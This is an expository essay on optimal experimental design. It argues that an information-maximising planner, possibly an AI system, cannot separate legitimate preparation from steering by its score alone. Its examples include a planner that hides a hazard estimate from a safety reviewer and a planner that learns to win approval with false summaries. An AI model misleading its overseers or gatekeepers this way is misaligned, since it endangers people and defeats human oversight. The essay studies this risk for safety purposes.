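# Preparing an experiment versus steering which data will be seen

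## How an experiment planner comes to value steps that yield no data

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose which data to collect. A designer writes down what is unknown, builds a mathematical model of what each candidate experiment might show, and uses the model to find the experiments that should yield the most information for their cost. The subject began with farm trials in the early twentieth century. In *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) survey its present uses, from clinical trials and sensor networks to astronomy and nuclear physics. They count anything that produces data as an experiment, including the route of an aircraft carrying instruments.

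Much of the work behind any experiment produces no data. Somebody has to grow the cells, calibrate the balance, make the reagents that a chemical or biological test needs, and drive the van to the site. A planner that scores a whole series of experiments by the information they will yield rightly gives credit for this work. The same score can also give credit for steering, which means determining what data will appear by such means as falsifying records or improperly pressuring the people who control observation. Anyone who hands the planning of research to an automatic procedure needs a way to permit preparation while ruling out steering. The problem arises in proposals for scientific AI such as Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' design for a system that explains and predicts without goals of its own.

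A planner can be a formula on paper or a trained neural network. It assigns a score to each available action and picks the one with the highest score. It "values" a step only in the sense that the step raises the score.

### What one experiment is worth

Call the unknown fact or parameter that the experiments should reveal the target quantity, and write it θ. Before any data arrive, a learner assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ. These probabilities are the prior. After the learner takes the data y into account they become the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other:

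p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

Here p(y | θ) is the chance of seeing y if θ is the truth, and p(y) is the chance of seeing y overall.

The next ingredient is a measure of how unsure the learner is. The usual one is entropy, in bits:

H(θ) = − Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

For a yes/no question, the entropy formula has only two terms, and h(p) denotes the entropy when one answer has probability p. Even odds give h(0.5) = 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no question. Odds of 60 to 40 give h(0.4) = 0.971 bits, which is almost as uncertain as even odds. Odds of 95 to 5 give h(0.05) = 0.286 bits, and certainty gives zero.

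An experiment is worth the amount by which it should lower this number. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the planner averages over all the results that the model allows, each weighted by its probability. This average is the expected information gain:

I(θ; Y) = H(θ) − H(θ | Y)

The last term is the average entropy of the posterior once the data Y are in. Information theorists know the same quantity as the mutual information between θ and Y, and it is symmetric, so one can also compute it from the side of the data:

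I(θ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | θ)

In words, this is the uncertainty about what the instrument will read, minus the part due to noise, which would remain even if the truth were known. The second form is often easier to work with.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this criterion in 1956. Other criteria score an experiment by, for example, the variance of an estimate or the loss from a wrong decision. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, defend information gain as the general-purpose choice. A researcher with a specific goal, such as a point estimate with a small squared error, can score experiments by that goal, while one without such a goal can at least try to learn as much as possible.

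### Adding up a campaign

Most research takes more than one experiment. A campaign is a sequence of actions and experiments that the planner plans and scores as a whole, and the chain rule of mutual information splits its total gain into one term per step:

I(θ; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = I(θ; Y₁) + I(θ; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(θ; Yₙ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁)

Each term is what a step adds beyond what the earlier data have revealed. A second thermometer beside the first adds little, because the first reading already provides most of the information the second would.

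Expected information gains still add up when the choice of the second experiment depends on the result of the first, as it usually does in a real campaign. Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, proved that for any fixed policy (a rule that turns the current situation into the next action), the expected gains of the separate steps sum to the expected gain from the first prior to the last posterior. The proof uses a telescoping sum. The logarithm of the ratio of the last posterior to the first prior equals the sum of the logarithms of one-step ratios, and averaging each of these over the possible data gives the expected gain of that step.

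The theorem compares two ways of scoring one policy. It does not guarantee that taking the biggest gain at each step leads to the biggest total, and in general it won't. A greedy planner picks each step for the information that step alone will yield, while a lookahead planner counts the information the whole remaining campaign will yield. They choose differently whenever a step changes what later experiments can show.

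An equation for lookahead planning has to specify what a step can change. A step can change the belief state, b, which is the posterior over θ so far. It can also change the physical state, s, which is the condition of the equipment, materials, specimens and surroundings. Huan and colleagues explain that the belief state alone is not enough if the probability of the next reading depends on what earlier steps did, because two campaigns can then reach the same posterior and still face different prospects. Their example is a mobile sensor, whose position limits where it can go next. They also describe a fluid study in which the first experiment involves choosing the shape of an obstacle to put in the flow, and the second involves choosing where on that obstacle to mount a pressure sensor, so the first choice affects what the second experiment can measure.

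With both states in hand, the value of being at step k is

Vₖ(b, s) = maxₐ E[ gₖ + Vₖ₊₁(b′, s′) ],  with Vₙ₊₁ = 0

This is a Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. Here a is the action, E is the average over the possible data, and the immediate gain gₖ is the drop in entropy at this step. The new belief b′ comes from Bayes' rule, and the new physical state s′ comes from the action's effect on the world. One solves the equation backwards, from the last step to the first. Without the term Vₖ₊₁, the equation describes the greedy planner.

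Now take an action that yields no data. Its immediate gain is zero and it leaves the belief where it was, so its whole worth is Vₖ₊₁(b, s′), the value of starting the next step from a better physical state. A lookahead planner chooses it over a measurement when

Vₖ₊₁(b, s′) > E[ gₖ + Vₖ₊₁(b′, s) ]

for that measurement, that is, when the improved state is worth more than a reading now plus whatever the old state still allows afterwards. (The measurement here leaves the physical state alone.) For a greedy planner the left side of the comparison is always zero.

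### A reagent and a poor assay

In a small example, a laboratory wants to know whether a sample contains a certain protein, and the odds are even. The campaign has two time slots. The laboratory can run an assay, or test, right away, but it gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, whether or not the protein is present. The laboratory can instead spend a slot making a reagent, which yields no reading but reduces the assay's error rate to 5%.

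At even odds, a single run of the poor assay reports yes half the time, so the uncertainty about its reading is 1 bit. Because the assay has a 40% error rate, knowing the truth would still leave h(0.4) = 0.971 bits of uncertainty about the reading. The information gain from the run is therefore 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits.

A second run adds slightly less information. After the first reading the odds are 60 to 40, so the chance that the second reading agrees with the first is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The uncertainty about the second reading is h(0.52) = 0.999 bits. Subtracting the noise, still 0.971 bits, leaves 0.028 bits. The two runs together give 0.057 bits.

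The posterior gives the same answer by the other route. In 52% of campaigns the two readings agree, the favoured answer rises to a probability of 0.36 / 0.52 = 69%, and 0.890 bits of entropy remain. In the other 48% the readings disagree and cancel out, and the learner is back at even odds with a full bit of entropy. The average is 0.52 × 0.890 + 0.48 × 1 = 0.943 bits, which is 0.057 below the start. (The disagreeing campaigns also show why the sum over steps is a statement about averages. In those campaigns the second reading raises the entropy, from 0.971 back to 1.)

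If the laboratory makes the reagent first, slot one brings nothing. Slot two brings 1 − h(0.05) = 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits.

| First slot | Second slot | Bits from first | Bits from second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor assay | Poor assay | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.057 |
| Poor assay | Make reagent | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Make reagent | Assay with reagent | 0 | 0.714 | 0.714 |

The lookahead planner works backward from the right-hand side of this table. In the last slot, an assay yields 0.714 bits if the reagent is on the shelf, and 0.028 bits if it isn't and one reading has already been taken. The planner then scores each option for the first slot by adding its immediate yield to the yield of the assay that follows. Making the reagent scores 0 + 0.714 = 0.714 bits, more than twelve times the 0.029 + 0.028 = 0.057 bits for running the assay.

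In the first slot, the greedy planner compares the assay's expected information, 0.029, with 0 for making the reagent, and runs the assay. In the second slot it compares 0.028 with 0 and runs the assay again. Given a hundred slots, it would run the assay in all of them, because one more reading from a poor assay always has some expected information and making a reagent has none. Yet it would take close to fifty readings from the poor assay to match one reading with the reagent. A greedy planner would make the reagent only if every option scored zero and the tie happened to be broken in the reagent's favor.

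The reagent in this example would justify the lost slot even with a much higher error rate, up to about 36%. It could also justify the slot if the synthesis were unreliable. Suppose the synthesis works only one time in twenty and the laboratory falls back on the poor assay whenever it fails. The expected gain is then 0.05 × 0.714 + 0.95 × 0.029 = 0.063 bits, which is still more than two runs of the assay would give. A planner that looks ahead will therefore take a step that yields no data and will probably fail, if the instrument it could provide is good enough.

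Foresight leads the planner to make the reagent first. A batch planner, which fixes every step in advance and never adapts to results, would do the same, since it scores the two slots together. Greedy planning adapts to results but has no foresight, while lookahead planning has both.

### Sensors that have to travel

Published work on sequential design has mostly studied a simpler kind of physical state, the position of a vehicle. In the standard problem, a chemical leaks from an unknown point and spreads through the air, and a vehicle carries a sensor that measures the concentration at its current position. The vehicle can move only so far between measurements, and movement usually carries a penalty. The target quantity is the location of the source, and the planner decides where to send the vehicle.

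In Huan and Marzouk's one-dimensional example, a vehicle starts at position 5.5 and takes two measurements of a plume whose source is probably somewhere around zero. The air is still before the first measurement, and then a strong wind carries the plume ten units to the right before the second. The vehicle can travel at most three units at a time. The greedy policy sends it left, towards the plume, and then has to send it back to the right to follow the plume. The lookahead policy generally moves it right first, to a place where there is little to measure yet, so that it is well placed when the plume arrives. Over 1,000 simulated campaigns, the lookahead policy averaged 0.15 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the greedy policy 0.07, each with a standard error of 0.02, after subtracting penalties for operation and movement.

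Shen and Huan moved the problem to a square and made the first case more extreme by switching the source on just after the first measurement, so that the first reading contains only noise. The vehicle starts in the centre, but the best places for the second measurement are the corners. Diffusion carries information about the distance to a source but not its direction, so a reading narrows the source down to an arc around the sensor, and the part of that arc inside the square is on average smallest when the sensor is in a corner. The greedy policy leaves the vehicle in the centre for the first measurement, because moving carries a penalty and no position offers a signal. The lookahead policy moves it towards a corner despite the penalty. In one campaign that they trace in detail, the penalty for the early move was 0.040, and the final scores were 2.941 for lookahead and 2.022 for greedy. The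 averages over 10,000 campaigns are much closer, at 0.615 and 0.552.

Like synthesizing the reagent, driving across the field yields no data itself, and it is also risky. The lookahead policy had more low-scoring campaigns than the greedy one, mostly when the source turned out to be far from the corner the vehicle had headed for. Its average score was still higher because its good campaigns scored better than the greedy policy's.

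Two further cases add batch planning to the comparison. In the second case, a wind picks up over time and movement is not penalized, so the scores measure only information gained: 1.94 bits for lookahead, 1.82 for batch and 1.70 for greedy. The batch and lookahead policies both start by heading downwind, while the greedy policy heads roughly the opposite way, to the best spot for the first reading alone. The third case has four measurements, and the strength and width of the source are also unknown. Lookahead again does best, but greedy planning beats batch planning, so adapting to results helped more than foresight.

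| Problem | Greedy | Batch | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and Marzouk: wind starts between readings | 0.07 | – | 0.15 |
| Huan and Marzouk: precise sensor under a condition | – | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Shen and Huan: source off at first reading | 0.552 | – | 0.615 |
| Shen and Huan: rising wind, free movement | 1.178 | 1.264 | 1.344 |
| Shen and Huan: four readings, more unknowns | 3.057 | 2.856 | 3.435 |

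All the scores in the table are in nats, and all except those in the fourth row have costs subtracted. A dash means the paper has no such comparison.

These numbers come from simulations in which the planner's model of the world is exactly right, and the researchers built several of the cases to bring out the advantage of looking ahead. They therefore show that preparation can improve an information score, but give little idea of how often it would do so in a working laboratory. The policies learned to prepare without being told to. The early move towards the corner emerged when Shen and Huan trained a neural network on simulated campaigns, each with a source location drawn from the prior, and adjusted the network to raise the final score. That score contained the information gain and, in two of the cases, a penalty for movement, but no bonus for good positioning.

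Greedy planning is still common because it is easy to program and works when nobody knows how many experiments there will be. Exact lookahead is far harder because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, but approximating it now takes less computing time. On a two-experiment benchmark with a known solution, the 2016 method needed nearly seven hours on a laptop to run 10,000 simulated campaigns with its finished policy, and the 2021 method needed four seconds. Both came within about one per cent of the best possible score.

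A more recent result suggests caution about lookahead. *Bayesian Experimental Design via Contrastive Diffusions* (Iollo, Heinkelé and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that plans one measurement at a time on a related task with two hidden sources and thirty measurements. It scored 30% higher, on a lower bound for the information gained, than a reinforcement-learning method that plans for the whole sequence. The methods also differ in other ways, including how they handle the posterior, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning ahead. Still, the result fits the theory. In this task, the planner can take each measurement at any point, regardless of where it took the last one. It has no vehicle to move and no physical state to improve, so planning ahead offers much less benefit, and a good one-step method can easily beat a rough approximation to a longer plan.

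In Huan and Marzouk's second case, the second row of the table, the vehicle carries a coarse sensor and a precise one. The precise sensor is reserved for situations with a good chance of locating the source, which here means that the posterior variance, initially 4, must be below 3. The lookahead policy sends the vehicle left for its first reading, despite the higher movement cost, because a reading there is more likely to bring the variance below 3. About 55% of its campaigns qualified for the precise sensor, compared with 8% under the batch plan. Those that qualified had an average score of 0.51 and the rest averaged −0.01, so nearly all of the policy's score came from gaining access to the precise sensor.

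In that simulation, the policy could satisfy the rule only by learning something about the source, and it did so honestly. But the Bellman equation doesn't treat such a rule separately. The condition for using the precise sensor enters through its effect on later data, as the wind does and as a reagent would. A planner in a real laboratory would find many more ways to change what it can later observe. Some would involve records, specimens and the people who grant access, and the objective could reward those as well.

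## What counts as preparation and what counts as steering

Making a reagent and forging a logbook entry both change what data a laboratory will later hold. Anyone who wants a planner to make reagents but never forge entries needs to define preparation and steering by how an action works, because a planner has no motives to inspect.

### The parts of preparation

Preparation is a change to the physical state that makes a later experiment on an unchanged target more informative, by means open to the people responsible. In the notation used for lookahead planning, an action that turns the physical state s into s′ makes a later experiment more informative when

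I(θ; Y | s′) > I(θ; Y | s)

where Y is the result of that experiment and θ, the target quantity, has the same value before and after the action.

Some useful actions do not change the physical state. Reanalyzing last year's readings with a better statistical method may teach a great deal, but it is analysis. Drawing up a schedule is planning, and it changes nothing physical until somebody acts on it. The physical state includes access as well as what is on the bench. A signed permit or a key to the cold store changes which experiments a laboratory can run.

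The target is unchanged as long as the quantity being measured stays the same, even if the object is altered. A chemist who grinds up a seed to find out how much oil it held destroys the seed but doesn't change how much oil it held. In the protein example, mixing the reagent into the sample doesn't affect whether the sample contained the protein. Mixing in some of the protein would, and the next assay would then very reliably detect protein that the laboratory had added.

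A synthesis that fails still counts as preparation if its chance of success justified the attempt, because expected information is an average over possible outcomes. Rearranging the shelves usually doesn't count as preparation, even if it is harmless.

Openness is the hardest part to define exactly. Roughly, an action is open if the people responsible can learn what it is and what it is for, in terms they can check, and can stop it. They don't need to approve each small adjustment, since a written procedure they have agreed to covers routine work. But suppose a technician recalibrates a balance overnight and tells nobody. Although the new readings are better, a colleague who pools Monday's weights with Tuesday's can't know that the scale shifted in between. This isn't preparation, and if the technician was merely careless, it isn't steering either. Much of ordinary laboratory life, including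 waste and honest mistakes, fits neither definition.

### Choosing data and steering data

Every experimenter determines which data will appear. An astronomer who points a telescope at one galaxy gets no readings from the others that night. The vehicle in Shen and Huan's simulations determined which data it would collect when it set off for a corner of the square. If that were enough to count as steering, all experimental design would be steering, so the fault in steering must lie in how the data are chosen.

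Data reaches the learner through a series of steps, and each of the four kinds of steering interferes at a different point. First, somebody permits the experiment. The target quantity then affects a specimen, the specimen affects an instrument, and the instrument gives a reading. The reading goes into a record, perhaps after someone has decided which readings to keep, and the learner works from the record.

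Falsifying the record breaks the link between what happened and what the learner is told. It includes inventing, altering, misdating or erasing a reading, and tampering with an instrument so that its output no longer depends on the specimen in the way the learner assumes. For example, a thermometer with a heater hidden beside it produces a false record even if the clerk copies every number correctly.

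A researcher can steer the data without falsifying any numbers, by keeping or dropping readings according to what they show. The learner then treats the kept readings as if they were all of them. For example, a researcher who weighs all the mice but keeps only the heavy ones gets a wrong answer to the original question. Weighing only adult mice is different, because it narrows the question and the researcher can say so. Repeating a test until it gives the desired result and then reporting only the last run is also steering.

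Changing the thing under study changes the quantity being measured. Counting the live fish in a pond is difficult, but it becomes very easy once someone has poisoned the pond. The count is then accurate and the record is complete, but they don't show how many fish the pond held before the poisoning, which is what people wanted to know.

The remaining kind is improperly influencing the people or rules that decide what may be observed. A planner might deceive a safety officer, threaten a clerk or edit the list of who has access to which files. The data can still be genuine and complete, and the target unchanged. The only fault is in how the planner got permission, so the definition of preparation must require openness as well as an unchanged target.

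### Sorting one laboratory's actions

The definitions give quick verdicts on some familiar actions and only conditional ones on others.

| Action | Verdict | What could change or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating a balance against a standard weight | Preparation | Adjusting it until the specimen gives the expected weight falsifies the record |
| Moving a sensor | Preparation | Moving it to where the readings will look good slants the selection |
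| Breeding a uniform mouse strain | Unclear | Whether the question concerns this strain or mice in general |
| Discarding a contaminated sample | Unclear | When and how the contamination came to light |
| Discarding an awkward sample | Steering | A fault that an inspection of every sample would have caught |
| Persuading an ethics board | Unclear | The accuracy of the case and the means of persuasion |

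Moving a sensor is usually the safest entry in the table. The vehicles in the simulations went where a reading would reveal the most about the source, whichever way the answer turned out. But a town that has to monitor its average air quality could move its only monitor from the main road to a park because the park is likely to give cleaner readings. That would be steering, even though the instrument works perfectly and every reading is true.

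Whether discarding a contaminated sample counts as preparation or steering depends largely on when the technician checks for contamination. A technician who notices mould in a tube before running the assay, throws the tube out and logs the loss has improved the stock of specimens. But if the technician looks for mould only in tubes whose results went against the hypothesis, the selection is slanted even if every discarded tube is mouldy, because mouldy tubes with welcome results stay in. Inspecting all the tubes, or inspecting them before anyone knows the results, removes this problem. It also helps prevent technicians from discarding samples only because their results are unwelcome.

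Mice of a uniform strain vary less from one another, so a drug's effect on them shows up more clearly, but the effect may occur only in that strain.

An ethics board decides whether a study may go ahead, so its approval changes what a laboratory can observe. A team that describes the risks accurately and answers the board's questions is doing ordinary preparation, while a team that hides an earlier injury is steering. Some cases fall in between, such as submitting an accurate but one-sided application or choosing the most lenient of several boards. Reasonable people will disagree about these cases, and the word "improperly" in the definition doesn't settle the disagreement.

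### Two simple tests that fail

Whether a step yields data now is a poor test of whether it is preparation or steering. Forbidding, or at least distrusting, steps that yield none would require no judgment about questions, motives or proper procedure, but it would rule out calibration, travel and the reagent that made the assay worth running. It would also allow much of the steering that does yield data, such as repeating an assay until it comes out right or using a probe that heats the liquid whose temperature it is supposed to measure. A planner could easily evade the test by attaching a trivial measurement to any step, such as recording the shredder's temperature while shredding a file.

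Another possible rule, allowing work on the apparatus and forbidding work on the specimen, would misclassify some cases of both preparation and steering. It would catch some steering, because changing the specimen is a common way to change the target. But it would allow the hidden heater and the crooked balance, which are changes to the apparatus. It would also forbid routine preparation, such as staining tissue to make cells visible, spinning blood to separate its parts, or adding the reagent in the protein example, which has to go into the sample to work.

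A list of permitted operations can't settle what counts as preparation, because the same operation can be appropriate for one question and not for another. For example, drying a soil sample is good practice when measuring how much iron it contains per gram of dry matter, but if the question is how wet the soil was, drying destroys the evidence unless someone has weighed the sample beforehand. A test that mentions only apparatus and specimens also fails to cover logbooks and ethics boards.

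### Epistemic and pragmatic actions

A distinction from cognitive science may seem to help here. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player turns falling pieces of various shapes and slides them sideways to fit them together at the bottom of the screen. A pragmatic action brings the player physically closer to the goal, such as moving a piece towards the gap it will fill. An epistemic action changes the world to uncover information or to make a mental task quicker or more reliable.

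Kirsh and Maglio's evidence was that players made moves that did nothing to get a piece into place. Players rotated pieces more often than the final position required. Some of these rotations came very early, while part of the piece was still hidden above the top of the screen, when turning it can reveal its shape sooner. Kirsh and Maglio put the time for a quarter turn by key press at as little as a tenth of a second, and estimated that imagining the same turn takes roughly a second. Players also sometimes slid a piece all the way to the side wall and back before dropping it from a height, which wastes moves but lets them reliably check the column.

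If moves are judged only by whether they bring the piece closer to the gap, all of these look like errors, much as making the reagent did by the greedy planner's standard. The Tetris results are good evidence that people make physical moves to get information without being told to.

The distinction between pragmatic and epistemic actions differs from the one between preparation and steering. It sorts actions by whether they make physical progress or make something easier to know. In a research campaign the goal is knowledge, so the two categories overlap. For example, driving a sensor across a field is physical progress towards learning something. Steering can also fall into either category. Bribing a clerk to open sealed medical files is epistemic because it uncovers hidden information, while forging a test result to win a contract is pragmatic. There is no need to separate preparation from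 steering in Tetris, because turning a piece doesn't alter its shape, which is what the player is trying to recognize. Nobody else relies on a record of the moves, and the player doesn't need permission to look at the screen.

### A chemistry campaign that AI systems helped to plan

In October 2026, Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, a company with a robotic chemistry laboratory, used AI systems to look for a new reaction. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, Google's Gemini 4 model and the company's own platform, Maria, "conceived and validated" a process in 31 days. The process joins amines and aldehydes, two common types of building block, in a single vessel. It removes a nitrogen atom and leaves a carbon–carbon bond, which is useful in making drugs.

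People did more of the work than that sentence suggests. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, the AI systems had instructions to explore promising reagents and keep everything in one vessel. Within three days they had an idea and a detailed plan. Maria then worked out conditions for 384 reactions, which took half an hour according to Inc. Russia. Chemists adjusted the plan before the robots ran it.

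The first round mostly failed. Some of the expected intermediate products formed, but the nitrogen stayed where it was. The chemists investigated and found that two ingredients present in nearly all 384 reactions were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI systems had noticed beforehand. One reaction without one of the two had worked. The chemists also did several experiments of their own before the next round, according to *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch report. They then had the AI systems plan a new set of reactions with that ingredient replaced and other conditions adjusted. In that set, 37 of 96 reactions succeeded, and in the final round six of seven did.

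Stocking and dispensing a different ingredient is preparation in the sense defined above, and a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. An experiment cannot yield more information than the uncertainty about its result. If a reaction either works or doesn't, a success rate of about 1 in 384 limits the information to h(1/384) = 0.026 bits per reaction, while a rate of 37 in 96 raises that limit to 0.96 bits. These limits use success rates that nobody knew in advance, and the chemists had also changed more than one condition. Still, they would have learned very little about which starting compounds suit the process by running another 384 reactions with the original recipe.

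Whether the replacement changed what was being studied depends on the question. If the team wanted to know whether amines and aldehydes can combine in this way, and which ones, a new ingredient doesn't change the answer. If the question had been whether the original recipe works, replacing an ingredient and reporting a success for "the recipe" would have changed the thing under study. The team reported the incompatibility, so readers can tell these questions apart. A write-up that included the 37 successes but left out the 59 failures would have slanted the selection, even though every result in it was true.

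Staff had done other preparation long before October. Molecule.one wrote in a 2025 post that existing software could not accurately interpret measurements from so many tiny and varied reactions, so the company trained its own models. These models are in effect part of the instrument. Training them makes no new compound, but without them the robots would have produced thousands of readings that nobody could use.

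An earlier campaign in the same laboratory shows openness more clearly. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* covers a project, announced in June 2026, in which Maria ran 10,080 reactions and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed the topic and the hypothesis. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, said that people wrote the prompts, made minor corrections to procedures and gave the final go-ahead on experiments. Afterwards they repeated representative reactions by hand, finding higher yields in 11 of 14 pairs of starting materials, and wrote the paper.

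A final go-ahead lets people stop an action before it happens, but they need an accurate account of what they are approving. UA.News reports that the AI systems in the October campaign made errors in interpreting the scientific papers they cited. Such errors are not steering. But if a planner's score rose whenever chemists approved its experiments, the planner could learn to favour false summaries because they won approval. That would improperly influence the people who decide what the laboratory may observe.

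## Why the information score cannot separate the two

A preparatory act and a steering act can earn exactly the same score, and when they do, no adjustment to the score will tell them apart. This follows from the definition of expected information gain, though the derivation does not show how often planners steer in practice. Some steering does earn a low score because it spoils the data, but someone supervising an automatic planner cannot rely on low scores to catch all steering.

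### Two campaigns with one score

In a variant of the protein example, again with even odds and two time slots, the question is whether a growth in a volunteer's liver contains the protein. The poor assay uses a blood sample and is wrong 40% of the time, but making the reagent cuts its error rate to 5%. An invasive assay uses a needle to remove a core of tissue, and it is also wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the protein is present. It can cause bleeding, so a safety reviewer has to permit it. The planner has estimated the risk, and the reviewer would refuse permission if they saw the estimate.

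In the reagent campaign, the planner uses the first slot to have the reagent made and the second to run the improved blood assay. In the permit campaign, it uses the first slot to send the reviewer an application that leaves out the hazard estimate. The reviewer grants permission, and the laboratory runs the invasive assay in the second slot. The needle doesn't change whether the growth contained the protein, nobody alters a reading, and the laboratory keeps every result. The planner's only fault is misleading the person who decides what the laboratory may observe, and that makes the application steering.

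The same table of probabilities describes both campaigns:

| | Assay reads positive | Assay reads negative |
|---|---|---|
| Protein present | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Protein absent | 0.025 | 0.475 |

Each campaign gains nothing in the first slot and 0.714 bits in the second. The scores still match if the reviewer might not be fooled. If the reviewer has a 10% chance of refusing anyway, the synthesis has a 10% chance of failing, and the laboratory uses the poor assay after a refusal or a failed synthesis, both campaigns score about 0.645 bits.

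The score can also favor steering, which is worse than a tie. If the laboratory can't make the reagent, a complete application is refused and leaves time for one run of the poor assay, which yields 0.029 bits. Skipping the application and running the poor assay twice yields 0.057 bits. Withholding the estimate yields 0.714 bits, so a planner that maximizes the score withholds it. Even with the reagent available, an invasive assay with a 4% error rate would yield 0.758 bits, and the planner would choose steering.

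### The argument by premises

1. A campaign's score depends only on the joint probabilities of the target quantity and the record.
2. Relabelling the possible records one to one leaves the score unchanged.
3. Some preparatory act and some steering act lead to the same joint probabilities, apart from such a relabelling.

It follows that no threshold, weight or horizon applied to the score can separate that pair.

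For the first premise, write R for the record of the whole campaign, including log entries for steps that yield no reading. As Huan and colleagues show, the expected information gain is an average over the joint distribution of target and data:

I(θ; R) = Σ p(θ, r) log₂ [ p(θ, r) / (p(θ) p(r)) ]

The sum runs over every value of θ and every possible record r. Since p(θ) and p(r) are the row and column totals of the joint table, the table alone determines the score.

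The second premise matters because the two campaigns don't leave identical records. One log contains "reagent made, positive" and the other "permit granted, positive". If we give every possible record r a new name r′, so that no two records share a name, then p(θ, r′) = p(θ, r) and p(r′) = p(r). Every term in the sum keeps its value, so the sum is unchanged.

That completes the proof for discrete records. For continuous readings, relabelling multiplies the probability densities by a factor that appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so it cancels. *Estimating Mutual Information* includes this result in an appendix of well-known facts, and *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves it for all continuous one-to-one mappings.

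Statisticians usually regard this property as a strength. Huan and colleagues count the corresponding result for the target quantity among the score's desirable features, since the value of an experiment should not depend on whether the unknown temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Like the choice of temperature scale, the difference between making a reagent and misleading a reviewer does not affect the score.

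The relabelling has to depend on the record alone. Suppose someone replaced each assay reading with a note of whether the reading was right. Anyone who knew the truth could recover the reading from the note, so the swap is one to one once the truth is fixed, but the note by itself carries no information about the protein. *Bayesian forecasting with information theory* (2024) gives a related warning that the information left after conditioning on some variables can change if a relabelling mixes those variables with the ones of interest. Swapping "reagent made" for "permit granted" does not mix variables in this way.

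The matching pair establishes the third premise by construction. One pair is enough to show that the score can't be a general criterion, but not to estimate how many such pairs a real laboratory would contain.

Any rule that uses only the score treats both campaigns the same, because their scores are equal. A threshold of 0.5 bits admits both, and a threshold of 0.8 bits rejects both. Doubling the weight on information doubles both scores. Looking only one slot ahead gives each opening step a score of zero. Discounting later gains shrinks both scores equally. Replacing the average with the worst case or the spread of outcomes doesn't help, because in both campaigns the learner ends up with a probability of either 95% or 5% that the protein is present.

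### Bad data, better models and greedy planning

Much steering gives worse data, and the score offers some protection when the planner's model includes the damage. For example, a reading invented without looking at the specimen is independent of the target and yields no bits. But the quality of data and the propriety of getting them can vary separately. Suppose the reagent cuts the error rate only to 20%, so that the assay yields 0.278 bits. A threshold of half a bit would then reject the honest preparation and admit the misleading application.

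The first premise holds however detailed the model of the world is, because the calculation averages over everything except the target and the record. A model that includes the reviewer could represent what the reviewer knows and predict that permission depends on the missing estimate. Any rule against misleading reviewers probably needs such a model, but using one would not make the information score reveal the difference.

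A richer model can change the score by changing the predicted consequences. If there is a 5% chance that the reviewer discovers the omission and stops the campaign before the invasive assay, the expected gain falls from 0.714 to 0.678 bits. This penalty depends on the omission being discovered, so a planner could reduce it by finding omissions that are harder to discover. Adding the reviewer's state of knowledge to the target quantity wouldn't help, because the planner already knows that the reviewer hasn't seen the estimate and has nothing left to learn about it. A criterion that examines the causal route from an action to its payoff could use the richer model, but it would be an addition to the score.

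A greedy planner gives no credit for either sending a misleading application or making the reagent. Whether it avoids the misleading application depends on how the designer divides the campaign into steps. If "apply without the estimate and run the invasive assay" is a single available action, its immediate gain is 0.714 bits, and the greedy planner picks it over the poor assay. If "make the reagent and run the assay" is also a single action, the planner gives credit for the preparation, but the two actions tie.

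### Blackwell's ordering of experiments

The trouble may lie in measuring information with a single number. Suppose one assay never gives a false positive but misses the protein 30% of the time, and another never misses it but gives a false positive 30% of the time. If the protein is equally likely to be present or absent, each assay provides 0.493 bits. A surgeon who wants to avoid operating on a healthy patient will prefer the first, while a blood bank that must keep out every contaminated unit will prefer the second. A finer comparison can therefore distinguish experiments that have the same information score.

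Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, intended his score for research whose purpose is knowledge, and contrasted it with a method by the statistician David Blackwell that starts from decisions. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Under this definition, one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker using the first can attain any expected losses attainable with the second. This condition is demanding because it covers every possible set of actions and stakes, and the losses must be attainable under each hypothesis.

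Blackwell also defined a relation that doesn't mention decisions. An experiment is "sufficient" for another if someone who has its result can add random noise, without knowing the truth, and produce data with the same probabilities as the other experiment's. Theorists call the noisier experiment a garbling of the better one. If P gives the probabilities for the better experiment and Q those for the garbling, then

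Q(z | θ) = Σ g(z | y) P(y | θ)

where the sum runs over the better experiment's results y, and g(z | y) is the chance of turning y into z. The noise g must not depend on θ. In the words of *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024), a garbling "adds the same noise M in every state".

The two assays in the protein example fit this definition. Take the result of the 5% assay and flip it with probability f. The flipped result is wrong if the assay erred and nobody flipped it, or if the assay was right and somebody did:

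0.05 × (1 − f) + 0.95 × f = 0.05 + 0.9f

Setting this equal to 0.40 gives f = 0.35 / 0.9, or 38.9%. The 40% assay is therefore the 5% assay with its result flipped 38.9% of the time, whether or not the protein is present. The reverse is impossible, since flipping the 40% assay's result can only give error rates between 40% and 60%.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) gives a short argument for why garbling never helps a decision-maker. Someone with the good assay can do the flipping herself and then follow whatever rule she would have used with the poor one, so she can do at least as well whatever her stakes and prior.

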